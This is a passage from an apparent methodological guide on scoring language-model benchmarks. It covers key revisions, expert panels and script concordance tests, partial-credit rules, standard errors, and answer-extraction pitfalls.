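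The EfficientQA ratings also show how much the result of a review depends on the standard the raters apply. One question was "who has the most superbowl rings", where "who" could mean a player, a team or anyone, including coaches. All three raters marked the question as ambiguous, but they disagreed about the answer "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is right if "who" means a team. One rated it "definitely correct", one "possibly correct" and one "definitely incorrect". A standard should therefore say whether an answer that fits only one reading counts as correct.

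### Unlisted answers in medical exams

Medical schools use a similar review in real exams. In a very-short-answer question, the student reads about a patient and types a diagnosis or a next step, usually in one to three words. A computer marks the answers it recognises, and examiners review the rest.

Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, tried this with 266 students at Imperial College London. A spreadsheet listed each different answer once. For a question about a heart tracing, the students gave 19 different answers, and the examiners accepted seven, all variants of "pericarditis". Marking each question for the whole year group took at most two minutes.

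*Very-short-answer questions* (Sam, Field and colleagues, 2018) reports a later, larger trial with 299 students and 60 questions. Two examiners spent an average of 1 minute 36 seconds reviewing each question, or about an hour and a half for the whole exam. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions in a test rank the people taking it, was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The scores had a smaller margin of error than scores on single-best-answer versions of the same questions.

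Nearly all research on very short answer questions had come from one group, so Dutch researchers repeated part of it with 375 students and with teachers who had little experience of the format. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* reports an alpha (a measure of reliability) of 0.74 for very short answers and 0.57 for multiple choice in one course, and 0.87 and 0.83 in another. Reviewing again took about two minutes per question.

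These results don't isolate the effect of adding answers, because the new format also removed the answer options. In the 2016 trial, only 42 students typed a test for ketones when asked how to investigate a suspected diabetic emergency, and another 165 picked it from a list. Fewer lucky guesses would raise reliability even if the examiners never accepted an unlisted answer. *Identifying academic success and underperformance* points out that students also take longer to type an answer than to pick one, so fewer questions fit into an exam.

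The exams show that the review itself can be quick if answers are short and many people give the same one. A tester can get closer to those conditions by asking models for one final answer of a few words. Replies that describe a plan will take much longer to judge.

### Models that arrive after the review

A model whose replies went through the review has an advantage over one tested later. Suppose model C takes the 200-question test after the first review and, like model A, gives 197 acceptable replies. Nine of C's acceptable replies were missing from the original key, and the review added only four of them. C therefore scores 192 out of 200, or 96%, while A scores 98.5%.

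In general, let *u* be the share of a model's replies that are acceptable but missing from the original key, and *c* the share of those that earlier reviews have already added. The model's score is too low by

*u*(1 − *c*).

For A, *c* is 1 and nothing is lost. For C, *u* is 4.5% and *c* is 4/9, so the loss is 2.5 points.

The remedy is to review the unmatched replies of every new model and then rescore the old models too. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automatic fact-checkers, has a procedure for this called Audit-then-Score. The benchmark contains 944 claims from research reports written by AI, each with a verdict on whether the evidence supports it. A fact-checker that disagrees with a verdict must submit its evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the verdict before the fact-checker is scored.

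Each round takes less expert work than the one before. Experts had to work on 621 of the test claims in the first round, when they wrote the original verdicts, and on 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits, which took about a third of their total time. Auditing a random three-quarters of the disagreements would have been nearly as good as auditing all of them. By the last round, 89.5% of the verdicts on a hidden set of claims with known answers would have been right, compared with 90.9% under the full audits.

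The bias could also affect the results in *DeepFact*, which tests its own fact-checker against rivals. Experts audited that system's disagreements in two of the three rounds. It scores 83.4%, while the best rival, GPT-Researcher, whose disagreements were never audited, scores 69.1%. Some of the lead may come from the key, but probably not most of it, because another rival, SmolAgents, scores only 68.8% even though experts audited its disagreements in the remaining round.

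### Wrong answers that get into the key

Reviewers sometimes accept a wrong answer because it is well written. In *DeepFact*, experts first judged the hidden claims alone and then saw a fact-checker's verdict and reasons. When an expert had been right and the fact-checker was wrong, the expert switched to the wrong verdict about one time in six. But the fact-checkers led experts to correct their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims and misled them on only 2.8%.

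Because reviewers look only at replies that were marked wrong, their mistakes help weak models most. If they wrongly accept 5% of bad answers on a 200-question test, a model with 80 bad answers gains four marks, or two percentage points, while a model with 10 gains half a mark on average. The wrongly accepted answers then stay in the key, so later models that give them also get credit.

A tester can measure how accurately experts judge claims by mixing in some that are already known to be true or false. Huang and colleagues did this with a quarter of the claims they gave to experts, so the experts had a third more claims to judge. Most of the false claims were made by altering a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect. Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of these test claims correctly, even though the reports were in their own fields.

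A stricter rule for changing the key doesn't clearly help. When Huang and colleagues required a human auditor and a model auditor to agree on every change, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 86% to 88% in one round and fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the next. The rule blocked both good and bad changes.

Some apparent errors are disputes about what the question means. Kamalloo and colleagues' example of a fluent mistake is InstructGPT's reply that Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, which they count as wrong because he won in 1976. But the 1976 ceremony honoured films from 1975, so a reviewer could reasonably accept the answer unless the standard specifies which year counts.

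Answers already in the key need the same scrutiny as new ones. In a set of 100 questions with lists as answers, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the key omitted some correct answers and included some that had no good evidence behind them. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* describes how they pooled the models' answers with the old key's answers and judged them all by hand. Reviewing only the rejected replies would have left the unsupported answers in the key.

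### Scores from different versions of a key

Scores from different versions of the key are not directly comparable. If model D scores 97% with version 2 of the key, it looks better than model A, whose published score is 94%, but A's old replies would score 98.5% with version 2. Testers therefore need to publish the key's version number with every score. They also need to keep every reply so they can rescore it, since a company may have withdrawn the model by the time the key changes.

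Testers can also delay changes to the key. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) has 500 questions about the internal documents of an invented company, and its makers expect systems to find relevant documents that are missing from the key. They score every entry on the public leaderboard with the original key and save corrections for a later numbered release. This keeps all the scores comparable, but systems keep losing marks for good answers until the next release.

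A tester who runs the models again with the new key, instead of rescoring their old replies, mixes the effect of the new key with changes in the models' replies. *LiveSearch* (2026) tests models on financial questions whose correct answers can change from day to day. Three models answered the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September 2026. DeepSeek's total was the same on both days, but it gained six marks on questions whose correct answers had changed and lost six on questions whose correct answers had not. Those losses can't have come from the new key, which was the same as the old one for those questions.

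When a question's correct answer changes over time, each answer in the key needs a date. When *LiveSearch* checked the answers from 14 September against the next day's key, four had become wrong, and a day later they were right again. Simply adding new answers to the key would give credit for out-of-date information.

Some testers avoid the problem by doing the review before they publish any scores. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, a trial run flagged 462 suspicious questions. Experts left 350 unchanged and corrected 112. In 58 cases they revised the set of accepted answers or the number of answers required. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) describes a benchmark with questions such as which papers use a given combination of datasets. Its makers checked by hand for questions that more than one answer fitted, and either added details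 to the question or added the other answers to the key. An early review can only find answers that somebody has already thought of, so later models may still give good answers that the review missed.

### Developers who argue for their own answers

A company can raise its model's score by appealing against the key, which can distort a comparison even if every appeal is justified. Suppose that only model A's developer appeals, and the reviewers rightly accept all nine of its answers. A rises to 98.5%, while B stays at 96% because nobody has reviewed the three good answers it lost marks for. A then leads by 2.5 points, but would lead by only one point if both models' answers had been reviewed.

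The remedy is to review every model's unmatched replies whenever a developer appeals. In the example, that means judging 20 replies instead of 9. A tester can limit the work by handling all appeals together on a fixed date, but a developer with a good case may then wait months for its marks.

A rule that favours the existing key also makes it harder to lobby for new answers. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, three judge models vote on each document. A new document needs a clear majority to be added to the key as required, while a document already in the key stays unless a majority calls it useless. Such a rule also keeps more good answers out of the key. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem with a middle category for documents that are relevant but not necessary, which a system can include or leave out without penalty. A tester could treat doubtful answers to list questions in the same way.

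The people who revise a key may have an interest in it too. Zhai and colleagues, who revised Humanity's Last Exam, all work at Alibaba, some on the team that develops its Qwen models. Their corrections may still be right, and rival developers can check them because Zhai and colleagues recorded what they changed in each question and why.

### Judge models as reviewers

Reviewing an unlisted answer is harder for a judge model than matching an answer to a reference, because the reference gives little indication of whether a different answer is also right. The judge models that Chandak and colleagues tested without a reference tended to accept wrong answers, and Kamalloo and colleagues found the same weakness in older models. When InstructGPT and GPT-4 judged 47 InstructGPT answers that contained unsupported claims and that people had marked wrong, InstructGPT accepted 30 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

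More recent results, from judges that can look up evidence, are better. Huang and colleagues had three fact-checking systems, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, audit one another's verdicts. In every pairing, auditing made the verdicts on the hidden claims more accurate. A weaker system auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse, which suggests that the evidence the systems had found limited the result more than their skill at weighing it did. Under *DeepFact*'s plan, models will handle most future updates, and experts will check the key periodically and whenever the changes add up to more than 5% of the verdicts.

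That arrangement suits factual questions, where a search can confirm or refute a new answer. It is riskier for the server question, because no document states whether calling in the specialist is a sound first step for this company. For that question, a judge model can still group the wordings and gather evidence, and engineers can make the decision.

If the judge also discards replies that look hopeless, the engineers should check some of the discards, because otherwise they would never see any good answers among them. If it discards 100 replies and the engineers find 3 good ones in a random sample of 30, there are probably about seven more among the other 70, and the engineers should read all 70.

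## Scoring against experts who disagree

Suppose 15 engineers independently choose a first step for the failing server. Nine switch customers to the standby, four copy the data and two call the database specialist. Before scoring a model against these answers, the tester needs to know why they differ. Some engineers may have made a mistake, such as overlooking that the standby is up to date. The question may be ambiguous, so some assumed the company could afford to stop taking orders and others assumed it couldn't. Or all 15 may have understood the same facts but weighed lost sales against lost data differently.

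When experts disagree, the tester can ask for their reasons, supply any missing facts and ask the question again, as when classifying a question. Any disagreement that remains is a real difference of judgement and justifies giving credit for more than one answer.

Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, collected written reasons for their answers from 209 medical students in Australia. Two students reasoned correctly but picked the wrong point on the answer scale by mistake. One question was ambiguous. A man had had stomach pain for three days, and the students had to say whether relief from antacids made an endoscopy more or less appropriate. The most common expert answer was "much less appropriate". Some students assumed the pain was recurrent, answered "more appropriate" and got no credit. Wan and colleagues rewrote the case to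 say that the man had never had similar pain before.

### The script concordance test

Those questions came from a script concordance test, which medical schools use to examine reasoning about uncertain cases. A "script" is a psychologist's term for a doctor's organised knowledge of an illness, and "concordance" means agreement with a panel of experienced doctors. The procedure, as Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) set it out in *Script Concordance Tests*, is as follows:

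1. Describe a case in a few sentences, leaving enough uncertainty for at least two diagnoses or treatments to be reasonable.
2. Propose a hypothesis, such as one of the diagnoses.
3. Add a new fact.
4. Ask how the fact affects the hypothesis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (much more likely).
5. Have the panel members answer the same questions separately.
6. For each rating, divide the number of panel members who chose it by the number who chose the most popular rating. The result is the credit for that rating.

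*Script Concordance Testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) describes a 58-year-old woman who has had dizzy spells for two weeks but feels well between them. One question might propose that brief interruptions of the blood supply to her brain cause the spells, then add that she has a history of high blood pressure. Another might add that a surgeon recently removed a skin lesion, to test whether the examinee recognises that this fact is irrelevant.

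If *nₖ* panel members choose rating *k*, the credit for that rating is

*cₖ* = *nₖ* / max(*n*₋₂, *n*₋₁, *n*₀, *n*₊₁, *n*₊₂).

Suppose that 9 of 15 panel members choose +1, 4 choose +2 and 2 choose 0. An examinee who answers +1 scores 9/9 = 1, one who answers +2 scores 4/9 = 0.44, and one who answers 0 scores 2/9 = 0.22. An examinee who chooses either of the two negative ratings scores nothing.

The panel members would average (9 × 1 + 4 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.22)/15 = 0.75 on this question. A score of 75% on questions like it is therefore typical of an expert, and a score of 100% requires giving the majority's answer every time.

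The argument for partial credit is that a minority rating may reflect a different but still useful reading of the case. Lubarsky and colleagues also note that the test supplies both the hypothesis and the new fact, so it doesn't show whether someone could have thought of the diagnosis or known what to look for.

Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 panel members for important exams and find little benefit in more than 20. They prefer doctors with broad experience of the field to specialists in a narrow part of it. They also advise against questions on which the panel's answers scatter widely, because those add mostly noise. Wan and colleagues likewise changed or discarded questions on which the panel split into two camps or spread evenly over the scale. A finished test therefore contains mostly questions on which the experts disagree mildly, and gives little evidence of how someone would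 handle a question that divides the profession.

### Popular answers, safe answers and small panels

*Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) reviewed research on the format and concluded that this kind of scoring "cannot be recommended".

If most of the panel shares an outdated belief, a wrong answer can earn full marks. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* (Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues, 2017) mentions a study that compared emergency consultants' judgements with published evidence on how far each finding changes the odds of a diagnosis. The results raised doubts about using the consultants as the standard.

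Lineberry and colleagues also object that the scoring makes the key logically inconsistent. To take an extreme case, suppose that seven panel members say the fact makes the diagnosis less likely (−1), seven say it makes the diagnosis more likely (+1) and one says it has no effect (0). Answers of −1 and +1 both earn full marks, while 0, which lies between them, earns 0.14.

Wan and colleagues judged the students' written reasons by the experts' own standard. They found sound reasoning behind 99.6% of the answers that earned full credit and 99.4% of those that earned partial credit, and faulty reasoning behind 99.0% of those that earned none. Defenders of the test can cite these figures to show that students who agreed with the panel did so for the panel's reasons, but the figures don't establish that the panel was right.

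Scores also tend to rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9. The difference could arise because the test measures good judgement, but also because doctors gradually pick up their profession's habits, good and bad. Where published evidence can settle a question, a tester should check the panel's answers against it.

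Another problem is that this scoring can favour cautious answers. Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed one test and found that examinees could greatly raise their scores by never choosing the extreme answers, −2 and +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the actual examinees.

That test had a panel of only eight, as Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) note in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*. They repeated the calculation for three tests with panels of at least 15:

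| Test | Average examinee | Answering 0 every time | Answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With the larger panels, answering 0 every time no longer beat the average examinee. It still scored over 50 on every test, and in radiation oncology it narrowly beat the average medical student, who scored 51.6. No real examinees showed signs of using the trick.

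A tester can lower the score earned by answering 0 to every question by removing questions to which the panel's most popular answer is 0. In radiation oncology, cutting these from 24% of the questions to under 7% lowered the all-zero score from 0.9 to more than 2 standard deviations below the average. But these questions test whether someone can recognise an irrelevant fact, so removing them narrows the test. For language models, a simpler precaution is to publish the all-zero score beside the models' scores.

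When a panel is small, the key also depends partly on who happens to be on it. Suppose half of all specialists would answer +1, 40% +2 and 10% 0. In nearly 30% of panels of 15, more members would choose +2 than +1, so +2 would receive full credit instead. Lineberry and colleagues found that studies of the test's reliability had generally ignored such differences between panels.

Nseir and colleagues' trial in Lille, with panels of 10 and 12, went badly. In cardiology, 91% of the students who passed the main exam got at least half marks on the script concordance questions, as did 91% of those who failed. The small panels may not be the cause, since there were only nine questions per subject and the students knew these marks wouldn't count.

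A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of how experts' answers divide, but it doesn't make the experts agree. The medical school at Angers used at least 15 experts for each test. Even so, 27 of the 88 students who left comments complained that the experts' answers varied too much, according to Kün-Darbois, Annweiler and colleagues (2022), in *Script concordance test acceptability and utility for assessing medical students’ clinical reasoning*.

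### Language models and extreme ratings

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 script concordance questions from several medical specialties. Nine of the ten question collections had not been released before, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have completed that training). The study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered only four models.

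PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists five of the published scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or outperformed students on several exams, but did not do as well as senior residents or attending physicians. They chose extreme ratings too often, especially the models trained to reason at length, and often failed to recognise that a new fact should change nothing. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. Reasoning training can't be the whole explanation for low scores, though, because o3, a reasoning model, scored highest.

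A score of 67.8% doesn't mean that o3 gave unacceptable answers to a third of the questions, because answers can earn partial credit. Experts don't reach 100% on such tests either.

The overuse of extreme ratings is also harder to interpret than it looks, because answers at the ends of the scale tend to earn less credit. When the panel splits 9, 4 and 2, a model that answers +2 instead of +1 loses more than half the mark, even though it agrees with most of the panel that the fact supports the diagnosis. Two models with the same medical judgement could therefore get different scores because one gives stronger ratings.

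A tester can check for this by merging −2 with −1 and +2 with +1. In the example, 13 of the 15 panel members would then agree, and the model would get full credit. However, merging also raises the score a model can get by guessing. On the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues analysed, random answers scored between 36 and 43 before merging and between 44 and 54 after.

Merging wouldn't help a model that rates an irrelevant fact as significant, so that error isn't just a matter of wording. Extreme ratings can also be a real fault, because on some versions of the scale +2 means that the diagnosis is certain or almost certain, and a doctor who believed that too early might stop looking for other causes.

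A model that scores low on this test may still be good at other kinds of clinical reasoning. Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* reports on another study, in which o1-preview outperformed physicians on some common clinical reasoning tasks. All five models in the table are also at least a year and a half old, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

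Some researchers have used language models as the panel. Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, built a key from the answers of ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot, each used once with course notes and once without. The 25 students who took the test averaged 22.8 out of 32. On a question about how a normal oxygen level bears on severe pneumonia, they averaged 0.15 out of 1. Because the panel included no doctors, nobody can tell from that score whether the students or the models misjudged the case.

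Such a panel is especially risky for scoring other language models. The six votes came from three products, so they were not independent. If the panel's models overuse extreme ratings, the key will credit other models that do the same.

### Experts who would accept several answers

A vote for one answer doesn't show which other answers the voter would have accepted. Six of the nine panel members who chose +1 might have thought +2 just as reasonable. Ten of the 15 would then accept +2, but it earns 0.44 because only four voted for it.

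*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the ratings that testers use to choose a judge model. Testers usually have several people rate the same replies, combine each reply's ratings into a single "correct" one, and pick the judge model that agrees with these most often. This method makes little sense when a rater finds more than one rating reasonable, which the paper calls rating indeterminacy.

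They compare two ways of collecting ratings. In forced choice, each rater must pick one rating. In the other method, each rater gives a response set, which contains every rating they find reasonable. When raters are asked whether a comment is toxic, the possible response sets are {yes}, {no} and {yes, no}.

Guerdan and colleagues then break forced-choice ratings down into three parts: the response sets that raters would hold after careful thought, lapses of attention, and the way raters pick one option when they find several reasonable. In symbols,

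*O* = *F*(*Eθ*\*).

Here *θ*\* is the share of raters who hold each response set. *E* contains the probabilities that a lapse changes one set into another, *F* contains the probabilities of picking each option from a given set, and *O* is the resulting share of votes for each option.

Suppose that 20% of raters would accept only "yes", 40% only "no" and 40% either, and that nobody makes a mistake. If a share *t* of the last group picks "yes", the total share of "yes" votes is

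0.2 + 0.4*t*.

Raising *t* from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the share of raters who vote "yes" from 24% to 56%. The majority changes, although 60% of raters find "yes" reasonable in both cases. A judge model could match the human raters exactly on which options are reasonable and still look unreliable because it picks the other option when both seem reasonable.

This can affect practical decisions. Suppose a website blocks a comment when at least half of raters find "toxic" a reasonable description. The response sets give a figure of 60%, so the site should block the comment. If *t* is 0.1, the forced-choice votes give 24%, and the site would allow it.

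Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on eleven rating tasks and measured how well each did at jobs such as filtering content and estimating how common a property is. The judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets, though the typical gap may be much smaller. Their equation assumes that all raters are equally prone to lapses and choose between reasonable options in the same way, which may not be true of real raters.

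### One hospital board's decision as the key

Sometimes the experts discuss a case and settle on one decision, so the tester can compare a model's answer only with that decision. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used the decisions of a South Korean hospital board that plans treatment for cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas. Four models read pre-meeting summaries of 107 cases and chose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiation therapy, active surveillance and further evaluation. Each model answered each case four times, in separate sessions.

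| Model | Agreement with the board, first answer | Agreement, most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 66.3% |

The second column leaves out the few cases in which a model had no single most frequent answer. Jo and colleagues describe overall agreement as roughly 60% to 70%.

A model that disagreed with the board was not necessarily wrong. The board may have followed local practice or considered something about the patient that the summary omitted. Some disagreements also arose because the researchers recorded only the first treatment in each plan. Chemotherapy followed by surgery therefore counted as a different answer from immediate surgery, even though both plans aim to remove the tumour.

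In 17 cases, all four models' first answers differed from the board's decision. This was more common when the board had recorded low confidence, but only seven cases were in that group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It never happened in the 31 cases where surgeons judged the tumour couldn't be removed, which probably left fewer reasonable choices.

Agreement with the board is also weak evidence of good judgement. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with it 72% of the time. GPT-4o's first answers matched the board in 78 cases, one more than that program would have. The models were much worse at identifying patients for surgery, with F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.52.

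One decision per case can't show which of the models' other recommendations were acceptable. To find out, a tester could send the disputed cases to specialists at several hospitals and ask which recommendations they would accept, without telling them which one came from the board. Jo and colleagues note that expert teams have previously disagreed on whether a pancreatic tumour can be removed and how to treat it.

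### Proportional credit or a threshold

Once several experts have answered separately, the tester can give each answer credit in proportion to its support, as in the script concordance test, or give full credit to every answer whose support reaches a threshold. For example, suppose the 15 engineers are asked which steps they would accept. All 15 accept switching to the standby, 12 accept copying the data and 9 accept calling in the specialist.

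| Rule | Switch (9 votes) | Copy (4 votes) | Specialist (2 votes) | Average for the 15 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit only for the most popular answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Proportional credit | 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Full credit for at least 3 votes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Full credit if at least half would accept it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Proportional credit makes sense when the aim is to weigh evidence as experienced people do, because the model should then match the distribution of their ratings. It suits the server question less well. A model that always protects the data first would get 44% on questions like this one, even if nearly every engineer would be content with its choice. The model could raise its score by predicting what most engineers would say, without getting any better at repairing servers.

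A threshold gives equal credit to every answer with enough support, which suits questions where any acceptable answer will do. But a single vote can decide whether an answer gets full credit or none. If 20% of all engineers would choose a certain step, a panel of 15 will give it at least three votes only about 60% of the time. Under proportional credit, one more vote for a minority answer in the example raises its score by only 0.11.

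The last rule in the table avoids part of this problem, because an engineer doesn't have to reject one good step to vote for another. It takes more of the panel's time, since each member must judge every answer. The tester should also let members mark an answer as dangerous and give their reasons. Otherwise a step accepted by eight of the 15 members would earn full credit even if the other seven know it would destroy the data.

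Testers should also score the models with the threshold one vote higher and one vote lower than the one they chose. If a different model comes first, the panel is too small to show which model is better.

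## Checking that the scores are reliable

A model that scores 70% on a test might have scored 67% if the tester had drawn different questions, run the model again, read its replies with a different script or used a different grader. A tester needs to measure these effects separately, because fixing one often does nothing for the others.

### Which questions were drawn

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from all the similar questions that the tester could have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on this draw and the score on the whole supply. For right-or-wrong marks it is

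SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 66% to 74%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. With partial credit, the variance of the marks replaces *p*(1 − *p*).

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of the questions about it. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Scoring select-all questions option by option raises the same problem, because 500 questions with six options each produce 3,000 marks from only 500 independent questions.

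Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely than their separate standard errors suggest. Suppose that on a 500-question test, both models answer 312 questions correctly, only A gets another 38 right, only B gets another 63 right, and both miss 87. A scores 70% and B 75%. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the 5-point gap has a standard error of 2.8 points, and its confidence interval includes zero. But only the 101 questions on which the models differ affect the gap. Subtracting the marks question by question takes this into account and reduces the standard error to 2.0 points, so the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Wang showed in 2025 that this pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful, meaning better able to detect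 a real difference.

The standard error describes a score. Internal consistency describes the test, and is high when the same models do well on question after question. For right-or-wrong marks, the usual measure is KR-20:

KR-20 = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)/*V*).

Here *k* is the number of questions, *pⱼ* is the share of models that get question *j* right, and *V* is the variance of the models' total marks. If success on one question is unrelated to success on the others, *V* equals the sum of the *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*) terms and KR-20 is 0. Cronbach's alpha, the measure used in the medical exam trials, replaces *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*) with the variance of each question's marks, so it also works with partial credit.

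Both measures depend on which models took the test. Suppose a test has 50 questions and 70% of the models get each one right, which makes the sum 10.5. If the models' totals have a standard deviation of 8 marks, *V* is 64 and KR-20 is 0.85. If the tester includes only models of similar strength and the standard deviation falls to 4, KR-20 is only 0.35. The same questions therefore separate weak models from strong ones much more reliably than they separate the leading models from each other.

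*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 tasks. Yet within two pairs of nearly identical tasks, the models ranked quite differently from one task to the other, with rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.24, largely because the scoring rules differed.

### Repeated runs and altered options

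Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can give a different answer. If the tester runs each question *K* times and averages the marks, the squared standard error is

(variance between questions + variance between runs/*K*)/*n*.

In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between runs. A second run cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

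Many testers instead set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely next word. Miller advises against this. The model may then always get a question right that it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always miss one that it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. The replies look stable, but scores differ more between questions, and in a simple true-or-false example the variance between questions triples. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee stable results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine points, because of the computing systems that ran the models.

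Money is usually better spent on new questions than on repeating the same ones. On MMLU, Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in the average score. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same number of calls on new questions first.

Changing a question's options in ways that shouldn't matter tests whether a model still answers correctly. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) made 26 variants of each of 1,273 medical exam questions. They shuffled the options, replaced a distractor with "none of the above", or offered the correct answer with only one distractor.

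| Model | Original questions | Average over the variants | Every variant right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 90% | 73% |
| MedLlama3, a small medical model | 74% | 69% | 18% |

The last column gives credit for a question only if the model answers every variant correctly, so a model that got each variant right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 26%. GPT-4o scored far higher because its errors were concentrated on certain questions. MedLlama3's original score was only 11 points below GPT-4o's, but much of it depended on how the options were presented. Both models are old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

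A faulty key can also make a consistent model look inconsistent on this check. A variant of the server question might offer only "switch to the standby" and "copy the data", with the first marked correct. A model that prefers to copy the data fails that variant, and therefore the whole question, even though it would never choose a bad step.

### Reading the answer from the reply

The audit's clearest example of a format problem is SecEval, a benchmark with 2,189 cybersecurity questions, 927 of which have several correct options. Models are instructed to "select the correct answers", but the wording of some questions suggests a single choice. The eight models that gave readable replies chose just one letter on 10.1% to 33.0% of the 927 multiple-answer questions, with a median of 26.2%. Exact match gave all these replies zero, so a model that had misread the format scored the same as one that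 knew nothing about cybersecurity.

These percentages count one-letter replies, and some models may not have known the other answers. The script allowed only five tokens, so it may also have cut some replies short. Gemma 4 answered one question with "D: Ensuring backend services" when the key was A and D. That question asked for "the controls", in the plural, so its wording doesn't explain the single answer, but Gemma may have reached the token limit before naming a second option. A tester can separate these causes by writing "one or more options are correct; list every correct letter", allowing longer replies, and counting how many single-letter replies remain.

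The five-token limit had a worse effect on GPT-5.4. The service running the model required a limit of at least 16 tokens, so it rejected every request. The script then searched the error messages for the letters A to D and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

The script that extracts answers from the replies can change the score even when the replies are sound. On another benchmark in the audit, the small model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the answer key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to, because it often gave the right letter and then kept writing. On a third benchmark, the script could extract an answer from only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 replies. Both answers were correct, and the script reported a score of 100% because it left out the other replies, whereas counting all 1,000 gives 0.2%.

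In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared ways of reading multiple-choice replies against the judgements of human readers. They used eight small models and 1,000 hand-labelled replies. The table shows agreement with the human readers for two kinds of prompt, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Reader compared with people | Model told to use a fixed format | Model told to reason first |
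|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| xFinder-Llama, a model trained to extract answers | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| A script with 18 text patterns | 0.98 | 0.84 |

A fixed format makes replies easier to read but can lower the models' scores. On science and mathematics questions, the models scored 2.5 points higher when they could answer freely.

Trained extractors also tend to return an answer when a reply has no valid one. For example, one model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". People labelled such contradictory replies invalid, but when Molfese and colleagues collected 1,000 of them, xFinder-Llama rejected only 1.9%. It rejected 10.9% of another 1,000 replies that argued for several answers. A model can therefore earn a mark on a single-answer test without committing to an answer. An extractor built to return one letter would also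 discard the rest of the reply on a select-all test.

### Who or what grades

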